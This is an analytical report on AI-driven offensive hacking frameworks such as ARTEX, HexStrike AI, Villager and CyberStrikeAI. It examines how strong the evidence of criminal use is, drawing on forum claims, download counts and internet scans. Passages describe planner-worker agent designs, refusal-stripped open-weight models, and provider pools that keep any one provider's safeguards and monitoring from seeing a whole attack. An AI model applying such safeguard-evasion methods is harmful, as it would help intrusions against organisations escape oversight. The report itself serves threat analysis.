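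According to The Hacker News (2026), the project's description lists CyberStrikeAI's main functions as finding vulnerabilities, analysing how an attacker could chain them, retrieving relevant knowledge and displaying the results. A dashboard shows the current state of the work. The operator supplies the target and presumably chooses a role. It is unclear how much CyberStrikeAI then does without further instructions, because its developers' term "orchestration engine" is as vague as "decision engine", the term HexStrike AI's developers use for their own software.

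Ed1s0nZ had already written smaller, similar programs. PrivHunterAI monitors web traffic and uses models such as Kimi, DeepSeek or GPT to check it for privilege-escalation flaws, and InfiltrateX scans for the same kind of flaw. Team Cymru lists both, along with a third project that puts invisible watermarks in documents, and takes the developer's projects as a sign of interest in exploitation. The first two fit that description, though a defender might also write them.

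### The assessment of the developer's state ties

Team Cymru researcher Will Thomas assesses that the developer has "some ties to the Chinese government". In intelligence work, an assessment is a judgement based on incomplete evidence. This one is based on two connections and a deletion, all visible on GitHub.

In December 2025 Ed1s0nZ submitted CyberStrikeAI to the Starlink Project, run by a research team at the Chinese security company Knownsec. Team Cymru cites published reporting that Knownsec works for the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. A few weeks later Ed1s0nZ added to their profile a second-level award for individual contributions to the China National Vulnerability Database in 2024. The same ministry oversees the body that runs this database, and Team Cymru argues that the reward programme gives the state access to vulnerabilities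 before they become public. Ed1s0nZ later removed the award from their profile.

These facts support only a weak version of the assessment, that the developer had dealings with organisations that have dealings with Chinese intelligence. A programmer looking for users has an obvious reason to submit a tool to a well-known company's project, and winning a prize for reporting vulnerabilities doesn't mean working for the organisation that awards it. Team Cymru reads the deletion as a probable attempt to hide the connection, but the developer may equally have disliked the attention. Nothing on the profile shows which explanation is right.

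Team Cymru also suggests a "high likelihood" that state-sponsored groups may use the tool. This is separate from the question of the developer's contacts, since any such group could download the public code without knowing who wrote it. Those contacts would matter much more if there were evidence that the state had paid for CyberStrikeAI or directed its development, but Team Cymru presents none.

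ThreatBook now sells a CyberStrikeAI Enterprise Edition alongside ARTEX Pro, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese article on Microsoft's analysis of ARTEX. The two frameworks, which began under separate pseudonyms, are therefore now products of one company.

### ARTEX and its origins

ARTEX is the newest of the four. Autumn-27 published its code on 26 July 2026, and the FBI dates its use in attacks from August 2026 at the latest. Press reports sometimes give the wrong release date. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*, for example, places its first appearance a year too early, in the summer of 2025, which makes its spread look much slower than it was.

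The original version of ARTEX had a Chinese-language interface, according to Microsoft's analysis, reported in Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026). The developer wrote that ARTEX was for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October, citing "the misuse of the tool", according to Phillips's *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (2026).

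ThreatBook, which claims to own ARTEX, says one of its engineers began it as a personal project, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a second-hand source. If so, ARTEX had a professional author from the start but was not a ThreatBook product when it was released. It is unclear from this account how the company came to own it.

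### How ARTEX turns a scope into objectives

To penetration testers, "scope" means the systems a client has authorised them to test. In ARTEX, the operator enters the scope, with or without a client's permission.

A goals model then breaks the job into objectives that the system can check, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. Villager leaves this step to the operator, who has to write down what counts as success. In an authorised test of an online shop, for example, the instruction "test the shop" gives an agent no clear point at which to stop. The goals model might replace it with "establish whether one test customer can read another's orders" and "establish whether an outsider can reach the administration page", both of which have a yes-or-no answer, at least in principle.

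Planner and worker agents then repeat the usual cycle of planning, acting and recording. According to @IT, which describes ARTEX's version in the most detail, the planner issues short instructions called "intents", and workers carry them out with a command line and security tools. Each time a worker adds an asset or weakness to the shared record, the planner decides what to do next.

In the shop example, one worker could compare the two customers' orders while another looked for the administration page. If the second worker found a forgotten test site, the planner could send a third to examine it without waiting for the other two to finish. The cycle continues until ARTEX meets its objectives or reaches a limit. A reporter agent then writes up each confirmed fault, with steps to reproduce it and a demonstration that it is real.

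Accounts differ on how much ARTEX does at once. Microsoft's analysis, as relayed by @IT, describes agents working in parallel, with more joining as soon as one gets into a system. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, which relies on an unnamed commentator, describes a planner that keeps an ordered to-do list and releases a task only after the previous steps have succeeded. Both accounts can be true if ARTEX holds back only the tasks that depend on an unfinished one. For example, a worker can't examine an administration page until another has found it, but it can look at something else in the meantime.

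ARTEX keeps its whole record in a PostgreSQL database managed by a single Go program. Its workers add to this database, which remains intact even if a model loses earlier information, though they can still add false entries. In PentestGPT in 2023, by contrast, the model itself rewrote the task tree.

### Tools and models in ARTEX

ARTEX comes with only 13 basic tools, according to @IT, far fewer than HexStrike AI or CyberStrikeAI, but it appears in reports of attacks more often than any other framework. It is mainly used to test websites and APIs, and a few general tools can cover much of that work. Operators can also add their own tools, and attackers often do. The number of tools is therefore a poor guide to what a framework can do, particularly when one of them is a command line from which an agent can start other programs.

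Microsoft says ARTEX can "use any AI model", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. That includes open-weight models altered to remove their refusals. An operator can also set up a pool of providers, and ARTEX automatically switches to another when one account runs out of credit or reaches its usage limit.

A pool is useful for keeping long jobs from stalling, but it also weakens each model provider's oversight. A provider may see only part of a penetration test, and that part can look harmless. Infobae reports that Microsoft warns that no single provider's safeguards limit what ARTEX does and no single company's monitoring shows all of it.

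ARTEX doesn't disguise its activity by default, and its many agents leave conspicuous traces in the target's logs by sending varied requests at once. Help Net Security reports that the UK's NCSC sees agentic frameworks in general as trading stealth for speed. The lack of disguise is consistent with the developer's stated purpose, since a tester with permission has little need to hide, but it is equally consistent with the developer not having added stealth features yet.

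### What is left for the operator

Microsoft writes that ARTEX needs little human interaction, although operators can step in through its console. The attacker-run copies that Check Point examined largely fit this description. According to IT-Online, their operators mostly checked on progress, asked whether a target had been compromised yet or changed the priorities. Operators did more in other cases, such as an espionage campaign in which CrowdStrike found that a person guided the agents at the key decisions, according to Help Net Security.

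The console lets operators work in several ways, but someone always has to run the server, pay for the models and enter the scope. A professional tester would also want to check the final report, because the reporter agent depends on the same kind of model that may have misread a result earlier.

### ScopeSentry

Autumn-27 also maintains ScopeSentry, an older tool that finds an organisation's internet-facing assets and scans them for vulnerabilities. Censys describes ScopeSentry as a widely used Chinese platform, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*.

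Large organisations often don't have a complete list of their own systems. For example, a website that a department sets up for an event can stay online for years after the event ends. ScopeSentry builds such a list, which includes domains and subdomains, network addresses, open ports (the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections) and the individual addresses within web applications. ARTEX can copy the list into its own record, so its planner starts with information about the target's systems. Censys describes ARTEX as an "AI agent layer" on top of ScopeSentry's reconnaissance.

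ScopeSentry finds assets and checks them for faults. ARTEX's agents choose which finding to pursue, try to exploit it and use the result to plan the next move. ARTEX can also do its own reconnaissance, so ScopeSentry's findings are useful to it but not essential. TechRadar's paraphrase, "an AI-powered version of ScopeSentry", doesn't distinguish between these roles.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Censys classes ScopeSentry as a threat artefact and counts it among the suspicious programs its internet scans found on machines running ARTEX. But the same developer made the two programs to work together, so an authorised tester would have good reason to install both. Finding them together is therefore much weaker evidence of crime than finding ARTEX with, for example, a server for controlling compromised computers.

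### The four platforms compared

Two similar open-source projects, PentAGI and Strix, often appear alongside these four. PentAGI is a system of cooperating agents. According to Help Net Security, Google's threat researchers list it with ARTEX and HexStrike AI among the frameworks that extortion gangs and espionage groups now use. Strix is mainly for developers who want to check their own software. Its agents test running applications and try to confirm each fault with a working demonstration.

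| | HexStrike AI | Villager | CyberStrikeAI | ARTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Author** | Mohammad Osama | Cyberspike | Ed1s0nZ | Autumn-27 |
| **Release** | 2025 | 23 July 2025 | 8 November 2025 (first code) | 26 July 2026 |
| **Design** | Tool server for an outside model, with a claimed decision engine | MCP client that splits a task into subtasks | Orchestration engine with roles and skills | Goals model, planner, parallel workers and reporter |
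| **Tools** | 150 callable functions, including housekeeping | Kali Linux containers, a browser and direct code execution | More than 100 | 13 basic tools, plus any the operator adds |
| **Models** | Claude, GPT, Copilot and others | DeepSeek v3 | Team Cymru names none | Any, including several in a pool |
| **What the operator still does** | Connects a model, gives it a target and judges the results | Writes the task and the test of success | Sets the target and follows the dashboard | Sets the scope, connects models and steps in if necessary |

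## Forum claims about HexStrike AI and the Citrix flaws

In September 2025 the security company Check Point warned that criminals were using HexStrike AI to target newly disclosed flaws in Citrix networking equipment. It based the warning on posts from underground forums, where users discussed the tool and some claimed to have broken in with it. Within three days, news outlets and a national cybersecurity agency were describing real misuse, although nobody had publicly connected the tool with a victim.

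### The order of events

The flaws were in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway, which companies use to direct web traffic and give staff remote access. According to Citrix's security bulletin of 26 August 2025, two were memory errors and the third was a fault in access control. The flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-7775 was the most serious because it could let an attacker run code on the appliance.

- **July 2025:** Muhammad (also spelled Mohammad) Osama publishes HexStrike AI on GitHub, according to Cybernews' *Cybercrime revolutionized with an AI “brain” that unleashes automated cyberattack mayhem*.
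- **Around 20 August:** version 6.0 comes out. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) described it in early September as about two weeks old.
- **26 August:** Citrix discloses the three flaws, releases fixes and warns that attackers have already exploited CVE-2025-7775.
- **The next 12 hours:** people on underground forums discuss using HexStrike AI against NetScaler systems.
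- **2 September:** Check Point publishes its findings.

Accounts differ on how quickly the criminals moved. According to the summary of Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025), the posts appeared "within hours of its release", meaning the tool's release, but the main text places them in the 12 hours after Citrix's disclosure. Only the second version fits the dates, because HexStrike AI had been public since July and even version 6.0 was several days old when Citrix announced the flaws. Cybernews reported a third version, in which attackers had exploited the flaws within hours of "their" release.

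The dates suggest that people had days or weeks to come across HexStrike AI, a free tool, and thought of it when a valuable flaw appeared. If criminals had seized on it within hours of its publication, that would have meant they were watching closely for new AI tools.

### What Check Point saw and what it inferred

Check Point saw people discussing how to find and attack vulnerable NetScaler systems with HexStrike AI. One poster, writing in Russian, claimed success against the new flaws. Some people also listed systems for sale that they had supposedly scanned with the tool. Check Point describes these in a caption as "seemingly vulnerable", so its researchers had apparently not confirmed that the systems had the flaws.

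The researchers also read HexStrike AI's source code. They found that a model could call a common network scanner as a simple function and that the software retried failed steps. They say HexStrike AI turns a vague order into precise technical steps, but in their example the model produces the command and a HexStrike AI function runs it. The code analysis supports the claim that HexStrike AI can start existing security programs for a model, but it doesn't establish that the two together could write a working exploit for a new memory error.

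In its summary, Check Point attributes its most quoted figure to the criminals, who "claim" to have cut exploitation time from days to under ten minutes. Later, the company itself says that a task of days or weeks "can now be initiated in under 10 minutes". Starting a task is much easier than completing it, and a person could already start an ordinary scan in that time. Check Point describes no timed attack, with or without HexStrike AI, so its report does not measure the tool's effect on speed.

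The summary also mentions attackers installing webshells, small programs that give an intruder remote control of a web server, in the same sentence as the forum discussions. That doesn't show that HexStrike AI installed them. Check Point's description of CVE-2025-7775 lists webshells on compromised appliances as part of the flaw's known exploitation and doesn't mention the tool.

### Reasons to doubt the claims

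Decipher's *Citrix CVE-2025-7775 Under Active Attack* (2025) reports that attackers were targeting the flaw before Citrix made it public, so somebody had a working exploit before the forum discussions that Check Point reported. Those earlier attackers could easily have carried out a break-in from late August. Such a break-in would be poor evidence that HexStrike AI was used unless an investigator found traces of the tool.

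Even if the Russian-language claim is true, it may not support Check Point's larger conclusion that the need for highly skilled operators and weeks of development "seems to have collapsed". The poster could have obtained an exploit from someone else and asked a model to run it through HexStrike AI. The report of success would then be honest, but another person would have done the skilled work. The claim supports Check Point's conclusion only if the tool produced the exploit or at least did much of the work on it.

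The Hacker News reported that forum users claimed to have exploited all three Citrix flaws, but Check Point had confirmation of real attacks for only one, CVE-2025-7775. Citrix's bulletin describes the consequences of CVE-2025-7776 as erratic behaviour and denial of service, and an attacker needs access to a management address to use CVE-2025-8424. The forum users could have exploited all three, but that claim needs more support than a claim about CVE-2025-7775 alone.

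The people offering systems for sale had a reason to exaggerate, since buyers will pay more for a target that looks easy to enter. They also didn't need to break into any systems to list them. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, identified more than 28,000 such NetScaler systems at the time. A list like the sellers' is evidence that someone scanned for the flaw or copied the results from someone who had.

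Forum users can also be sincerely wrong. For example, someone who trusted the agents in the failed cryptocurrency campaign would have reported thefts that never happened. Faulty exploits are common. In October 2026, hundreds of demonstrations that didn't work appeared online after patches came out for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites. Google's analysts described a flood of AI-generated exploits "that are claimed to work but don't", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

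The 2025 claims may still be true, but Check Point named no victim, and iTnews called the people making them only "alleged threat actors".

### What the Shadowserver counts measure

The Shadowserver Foundation (2025) counted over 28,000 NetScaler systems without the fix for CVE-2025-7775 on 26 August, the day of the disclosure. heise online's *More than 28.000 Netscaler instances vulnerable to Citrix Bleed 3* (2025) puts the total at over 28,200, including more than 10,000 in the United States and 4,300 in Germany. *Hackers use new HexStrike-AI tool to rapidly exploit n-day flaws* (Toulas, 2025) reported that the number had dropped to nearly 8,000 by 2 September, a fall of about 70% in a week.

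A system leaves this count when its owner installs the update or takes it offline. A break-in doesn't normally remove a system from the count, because an intruder can leave the flaw unpatched. The fall therefore mainly reflects patching and doesn't show how many systems attackers entered or which tools they used.

Check Point's warning about HexStrike AI cannot explain much of the patching either, because it was published on the same day as the lower count. Owners already had good reason to hurry. Citrix had urged them on 26 August to update, and CISA had added the flaw to its list of flaws known to be exploited.

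The count also can't show that the patched systems were safe, because an update closes the flaw but doesn't necessarily remove a webshell that an intruder had already installed. Shadowserver advised recipients of its alerts to check for signs of compromise.

### How "claimed" became "used"

Check Point's own report began to present the claims as fact. In one sentence, Check Point wrote that HexStrike AI "has been claimed to be" repurposed for exploitation, then described it as part of a platform "driving real-world attacks". By the end of the report, Check Point stated without qualification that people were already using the tool on active zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available.

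Some journalists qualified the claim that attackers had used HexStrike AI to exploit the Citrix flaws. The Register's headline was "Crims boast of using HexStrike AI against Citrix bugs", and The Hacker News wrote that attackers were "attempting" to use the tool. SC Media began by reporting that cybercriminals had used it to exploit the flaws, but later in the article described them discussing it on forums. Toulas wrote that the tool was increasingly used "in real attacks", citing Check Point's observation of "significant chatter". The headline of TechRadar's *New AI-powered HexStrike tool* also presents the use as fact, but the text says the tool "allegedly" helped.

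Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* also changed Check Point's claim that a task could be "initiated" in ten minutes. It reported that the task could be "accomplished" in that time, which turned a nearly empty statement into a remarkable one.

Official bodies then repeated the stronger version. On 5 September, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, published *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* (2025), which presents the misuse as established. *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of news about harm from AI, classifies the episode as an "AI incident" because use of the tool "directly led to harm", including unauthorised access and the installation of backdoors. The text is labelled as AI-generated, with a warning not to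 treat it as the OECD's official view. Nobody had confirmed the harm, but a researcher who counted the monitor's incidents without reading the entries would include it.

The entry lists nine articles, but they provide fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence. Two have the same headline, and the coverage by iTnews, SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine all originates with Check Point. None of the three adds a victim or a second sighting of the forum activity.

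### The developer's reply

Osama didn't respond to SC Media, but the HexStrike AI project answered Check Point on LinkedIn. It said that the framework was for defenders and researchers, "not to fuel malicious activity", and that organisations should automate their patching to keep up with attackers.

Osama defended the tool more fully to Cybernews, arguing that attackers often act chaotically, whereas defenders who automate can build systematic protection on a scale that manual work doesn't allow. He suggested that defenders use HexStrike AI or similar tools to simulate attacks, and connect those tools to their patching systems. He said this could cut the time a flaw is open to attack from weeks to hours. He also said his next version would have over 250 agents and tools and would adapt to zero-days in real time.

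These replies address the tool's purpose but don't show whether the forum claims were true. The argument about defenders has some force, since a scan could reveal a NetScaler appliance that its owner had forgotten. But someone still has to install the update, which may interrupt a service that staff depend on. Nearly 8,000 systems were still vulnerable a week after the fix became available.

### What forum posts can establish

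The posts are good evidence that by late August 2025 some people in criminal circles knew about HexStrike AI and were interested in using it against a flaw that was worth money. The offers for sale also indicate intent, because a person who sells a list of other organisations' vulnerable systems expects somebody to attack them, even if the seller made the list with an ordinary scanner.

Forum monitoring can also provide an early warning. Check Point's advice to patch immediately was sound whether or not the boasts were true, because other attackers were already exploiting CVE-2025-7775. For a defender deciding what to update first, acting on a false boast would have done little harm. Measuring the effect of AI on crime requires a higher standard of proof.

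To meet that standard, an investigator would need a victim's logs with traces of the tool or the attacker's own records of what the agents did, not just posts. Posts are also a poor basis for counting attacks, since one person can use several accounts and others can repeat the same boast. Google's listing of HexStrike AI among attackers' frameworks doesn't confirm the claims about Citrix either, as it came more than a year later.

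### Studies of underground discussion

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a 2026 study, researchers from the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde used machine-learning tools and manual sampling to search a database of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. They concluded that most cybercriminals lack the skills or resources for real innovation. They also write in the paper that they could find no earlier systematic study of how the criminal underground as a whole was adopting generative AI.

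Their findings on hacking tools address a question similar to the one the HexStrike AI posts raise. Many forum users asked for free access to AI products, including WhiteRabbitNeo, a penetration-testing project that began as open source. Yet a passage quoted by CoinGeek reports "very little discussion" of how, or whether, the tools were proving useful. The requests show demand, but if a tool worked well, users would probably also share some advice and compare results. The lack of discussion is only moderate evidence against successful use, because a criminal with a profitable method has reason to keep it private.

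A smaller study covered 163 threads on 21 forums from January to July 2025, just before the Citrix episode. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that 1,661 people wrote the 2,264 messages, so at least 1,058 of them wrote only one message in the sample. Because so many people posted only once, researchers have few chances to learn whether someone who praised a tool later benefited from it.

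Security companies disagree about how far attackers have adopted AI. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that attackers were not adopting fully autonomous hacking systems as expected and mostly used AI to speed up routine work. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* says most threat actors adapt existing models and tools because this is cheaper and more reliable than building their own. A free framework like HexStrike AI would suit that approach. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026), by contrast, describes criminals as already "advertising, selling, and deploying" AI-enhanced tools. Forum posts can show advertising and selling, but deployment usually has to be inferred or confirmed elsewhere.

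Thrive's *The AI Copycat Economy* (2026) reports that a single analyst counted 38 forum posts about AI hacking tools in December 2025 and nearly 1,500 in February 2026. The analyst takes this as a sign that a market is forming. The forty-fold rise could reflect real demand, but repeated advertisements or a wider search would also raise the count. The university study and Rapid7's report both came out before ARTEX was released in July 2026, so neither can show whether that framework changed what criminals were doing.

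## Downloads, copies and internet scans

Security companies have also counted downloads, copies of the code and servers on the internet to estimate how far the frameworks have spread. These counts are harder to fake than forum posts, but they record technical events such as file transfers, so analysts have to infer how many people were behind them and what those people wanted.

| Count | What it records | Why it can overstate use by attackers | Why it can understate it |
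|---|---|---|---|
| **Package downloads** | Each time a computer fetches the software from a public repository | Automated systems and repeat installations add to the total | One person can download a copy and pass it on |
| **Repository forks** | Each time a GitHub user makes a linked copy of the code | Many people fork a project and never run it | Anyone can download the code without forking it |
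| **Visible consoles** | Each server that answers a scanner in a way typical of the framework | One operator can run many servers, and authorised testers run them too | Scanners can't see consoles behind firewalls |
| **Traffic to victims** | Connections between a suspect server and an organisation's equipment | Another program on the server may have made the connections | Monitoring companies see only part of the internet's traffic |

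### Villager's 10,000 downloads

Regalado and Rousseau reported on 11 September 2025 that Villager had reached 10,030 downloads since its release on 23 July, an average of about 200 a day. During their investigation, they saw just over 200 downloads every three days. At that rate the total would have been only about 3,300, so if both figures are right, most of the downloads came earlier and much faster.

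Either curious people or automated systems could account for an early rush of downloads. Some organisations keep mirrors, which are complete copies of the public repository that fetch new files automatically, and security companies download new packages to check them for malware. A file path in Regalado and Rousseau's report shows Villager's version as 0.1.dev52, which under Python's usual numbering means the 52nd development build. If Cyberspike published even half of those builds, automated systems would have downloaded the package many times.

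Real users also inflate the figure. A company that rebuilds its test environment every night can download the same package 30 times a month without anyone opening it. The downloads came from computers running Linux, macOS and Windows. Automated systems mostly run Linux, which suggests some people installed Villager on their own machines. But Regalado and Rousseau don't separate downloads by people from automated ones, so the number of users could be a few dozen or several thousand.

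The count also doesn't show what users intend to do with the package. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* nevertheless claims in its headline that "hackers have downloaded it 10,000 times since July". Straiker's researchers must have downloaded the package at least once to analyse it, so the downloads that ITPro attributes to hackers presumably include theirs.

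Straiker reported sightings on VirusTotal, the file-checking service, but the uploads that Regalado and Rousseau describe in detail are of Cyberspike's earlier remote-access product, so they can't show who has used Villager. Regalado and Rousseau traced that product's installer to a submission on 10 December 2023, the day that version came out and more than 19 months before Villager did.

### CyberStrikeAI on 21 addresses

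A count of running servers comes closer to measuring use, because someone has to install the software and usually pay for the machine. Team Cymru found 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February 2026. It searched stored scan data for the tool's name in banners, the short greetings that programs return when another computer connects. Few addresses were running the tool when its code first appeared in November 2025, and Team Cymru describes the change as "a sharp increase in operational usage".

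The 21 addresses are a total for more than five weeks, and fewer were running at any one time. Team Cymru last saw 10 of them before the middle of February and the other 11 in the final four days. An operator who moves to a new server is counted twice. For example, two of the addresses belonged to the same hosting company in Singapore and were last seen on 23 and 24 January, so they could have had one user or two.

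Sixteen of the 21 addresses were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. Team Cymru expected this because the tool's developer speaks Chinese, and it predicts strong adoption among Chinese-speaking attackers. But people can rent servers in almost any country. The only address that Team Cymru links to an attack was in Switzerland, and the attacker spoke Russian. Team Cymru describes no attacks from the other 20, whose users could have been criminals, testers or students.

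### The campaign against FortiGate firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). FortiGate firewalls, made by Fortinet, control the traffic that enters and leaves an organisation's network. Amazon's investigators believe the attacker was a financially motivated person or small group with low to medium technical skill. They could follow the operation closely because the attacker had left plans, victims' files and program code on a publicly accessible server.

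The break-ins were simple. The attacker scanned for firewall management pages open to the internet and tried likely passwords on them. This worked because the firewalls had weak or commonly reused passwords and required nothing else to log in. Amazon saw no exploitation of flaws in FortiGate. The attacker also obtained the settings of each compromised firewall, which contained more passwords and a description of the network behind it.

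The attacker relied heavily on AI, but Amazon describes commercial services rather than an open framework. The attacker used language models from at least two providers to produce tools, plans and commands, and once gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network and working passwords, then asked how to reach more machines. A reconnaissance program, apparently written by AI, sorted victims' networks by size, looked for running services and ran an ordinary vulnerability scanner to produce a list of priorities. Some of the plans contained task trees and cited academic research on offensive AI agents, so the attacker may have read work like the PentestGPT paper, even if they never obtained the software.

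AWS found that even with this help, the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest, automated attack routes. When a victim had installed updates or closed the relevant services, the attacker couldn't fix the failed attempt and moved on to an easier target.

### Whether CyberStrikeAI did the work

The link to CyberStrikeAI comes from Team Cymru; Amazon's account doesn't mention the tool. Team Cymru looked up a server address that Amazon had shared and found the tool's banner there. It then checked NetFlow records and saw that the server had communicated with FortiGate devices. NetFlow records summarize internet traffic, including the addresses at each end, the time and the amount of data, but they don't include the content or identify the program that made the connection.

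Team Cymru's evidence shows only that CyberStrikeAI and the attacks shared a server, although The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker had used the tool "to execute the attacks". The scan and traffic records would look the same whether the attacker used CyberStrikeAI for the whole campaign, used it for some of the scanning, or left it unused and relied entirely on their own scripts.

The dates are inconclusive. Team Cymru first saw CyberStrikeAI on the server on 20 January and last saw it on 30 January, so its sightings cover at most 11 days of a 39-day campaign. Amazon lists the server as active until 18 February. The attacker may have hidden the console from scanners at the end of January and kept using it.

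Amazon's findings from the server are stronger evidence. AWS names several of the open-source programs involved and describes the attacker's own software at length. If CyberStrikeAI had organised the attacks, it should have left records of its targets and results, and Amazon's investigators had little reason to leave those out of a report about AI. They may not have published everything, so the absence of such records from the report is good evidence against a central role for CyberStrikeAI, but not proof.

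Other accounts of the campaign also focus on different software. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries*, which draws on the security blog Cyber and Ramen, describes the attacker's own two programs, CHECKER2 and ARXON. CHECKER2 used thousands of stolen configurations to connect to victims' networks and scan them. ARXON, a custom MCP server, passed the results to models such as DeepSeek and Claude, which returned step-by-step plans. According to Assured (2026), the attacker was using HexStrike AI in December 2025 and replaced it with ARXON within eight weeks.

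Weak passwords and custom scripts are enough to explain the 600 break-ins, and CyberStrikeAI was most likely one of several tools the attacker tried. The attacker went from a public framework to a home-made one in two months and was clearly experimenting. The report about HexStrike AI is second-hand, but unlike the forum posts about Citrix, it links that framework to a real attacker. It also suggests that the attacker soon preferred something else.

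### How many ARTEX consoles there are

Internet scans have covered ARTEX much more than the other frameworks. Check Point and Censys both published server counts on 5 November 2026. IT-Online gives Check Point's figures, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) has the fullest account of Censys's. On 24 November the cybersecurity company Infrawatch counted versions of the software instead, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Freedom Bunker attributes the number of forks to researchers at Datadog, which makes monitoring software.

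| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check Point | Systems that had hosted an ARTEX console at any time | 2,557 |
| Check Point | Consoles live on the public internet | 1,608 |
| Censys | Machines with a console open to the internet | 1,465 |
| Censys | The same, without two blocks of identical machines | About 815 |
| Infrawatch | Variants of ARTEX | More than 130 |
| Datadog | Forks on GitHub before the project closed | More than 12,000 |

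Check Point's total of 2,557 systems includes 949 that no longer had a visible console, although ARTEX had been public for less than 15 weeks. Some operators may have lost interest. Others probably put the console behind a firewall or moved to a new server, so the total likely counts some operators more than once.

The two live counts differ by only about 10%, which is close for companies that scan separately and identify consoles in their own ways. Censys has scanned the internet since 2015, when it began as a service that let researchers study devices online without doing all the scanning themselves, as Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) explain in *Censys*.

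Repetition within the counts creates a larger uncertainty. About 650 of the hosts that Censys found sat in two blocks of identically configured hosting, possibly with a single customer or company behind each block. Without them, roughly 815 deployments that look distinct remain. If Check Point's live count includes the same blocks, removing them lowers it to about 960. These lower figures are better estimates of how many separate people or teams run ARTEX, though the full counts may still better indicate how much attacking the servers could do, because one determined operator with 300 servers can reach more targets than a group of students can.

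Some of the published figures are less independent than they look. The FBI's notice of 13 November mentions more than 1,600 exposed consoles and credits unnamed "researchers", but the figure is almost certainly Check Point's live count. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) cites the same Check Point report for over 1,800 instances, which matches neither of Check Point's totals in IT-Online. TechRadar's article opens with "around 1,500 malicious instances", but later reports that Censys stressed that not all of them were malicious.

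It is also unclear what "exposed" means. UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*, which relays a TechCrunch article, describes the deployments as accessible without a password. Infosecurity Magazine reports only that the consoles are exposed to the internet, which could mean that a visitor reaches a login page. Check Point could read the full databases of only 10 instances.

ARTEX works without being open to the internet, and scans can't find consoles that operators keep private, so both companies expect the true number to be higher. Silas Cutler of Censys told TechCrunch that authorised testers may run some of the visible consoles, and it is unclear why so many operators have left them open. The visible consoles are a poor sample of all operators because they leave out those who hide theirs, so beginners are likely to be overrepresented and well-organised espionage groups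 underrepresented.

Scan records can still help investigators date an operation once they know which server to check. CrowdStrike published its findings on the attacks against South Korean financial companies on 7 October. According to TechRadar, Censys later established that open folders belonging to that operation had been online since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike's publication. Nobody could have told from the scans at the time that the server would matter.

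### What else the servers were running

Censys looked for evidence of intent by checking for other software on the same machines. Of the 1,465 hosts, 155 (10.6%) had at least one other program that Censys lists as a threat. Some of these programs, such as Vshell and Cobalt Strike, can control compromised computers and are serious grounds for suspicion. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, the list also covers other AI attack frameworks and reconnaissance platforms, including ARTEX's companion ScopeSentry.

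Because the list is so broad, 10.6% isn't an estimate of the share of criminals. Censys found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the ARTEX hosts. If it counts CyberStrikeAI as a threat, close to half of the 155 may have qualified because they had a second penetration-testing framework. The percentage could also be too low, since the 155 make up 19% of the distinct deployments if none of them are in the two identical blocks. An attacker can also keep ARTEX on one server and a control program on another, and then neither machine would stand out.

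Cutler infers that operators "appear to be using multiple agent frameworks side by side". An Indian government warning of 4 November describes a campaign that combined ARTEX with CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI, which supports his interpretation. However, a researcher comparing the frameworks would install the same set.

The 70 machines are also a sign that CyberStrikeAI has spread. Team Cymru found only 21 addresses of any kind in January and February, while Censys found more than three times as many in November among ARTEX hosts alone. The companies scan differently, so these figures don't give a reliable growth rate, but the increase is probably real.

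Forty-three hosts ran gateways, which are software for passing on or reselling access to language models. A gateway lets an operator send requests to several model providers through one address. Infosecurity Magazine takes this as a sign that access to models is becoming part of attackers' equipment. Ordinary companies also run gateways, often to control their spending on AI, so finding one on a host, like finding ARTEX, is weak evidence of the operator's intent.

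The clearest signs of criminal preparation came from 32 hosts, about 2% of the total. Their publicly accessible folders contained tools for later stages of an attack, including implants for keeping control of a computer. Censys could see these tools only because the operators had left the folders open, so the other 98% may include many attackers who were more careful.

### The withdrawal of ARTEX

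On 8 October 2026, the day after CrowdStrike's report and 74 days after ARTEX's release, Autumn-27 made the GitHub repository unavailable. According to Phillips, the developer announced that ARTEX would become closed source, with no further public versions or maintenance.

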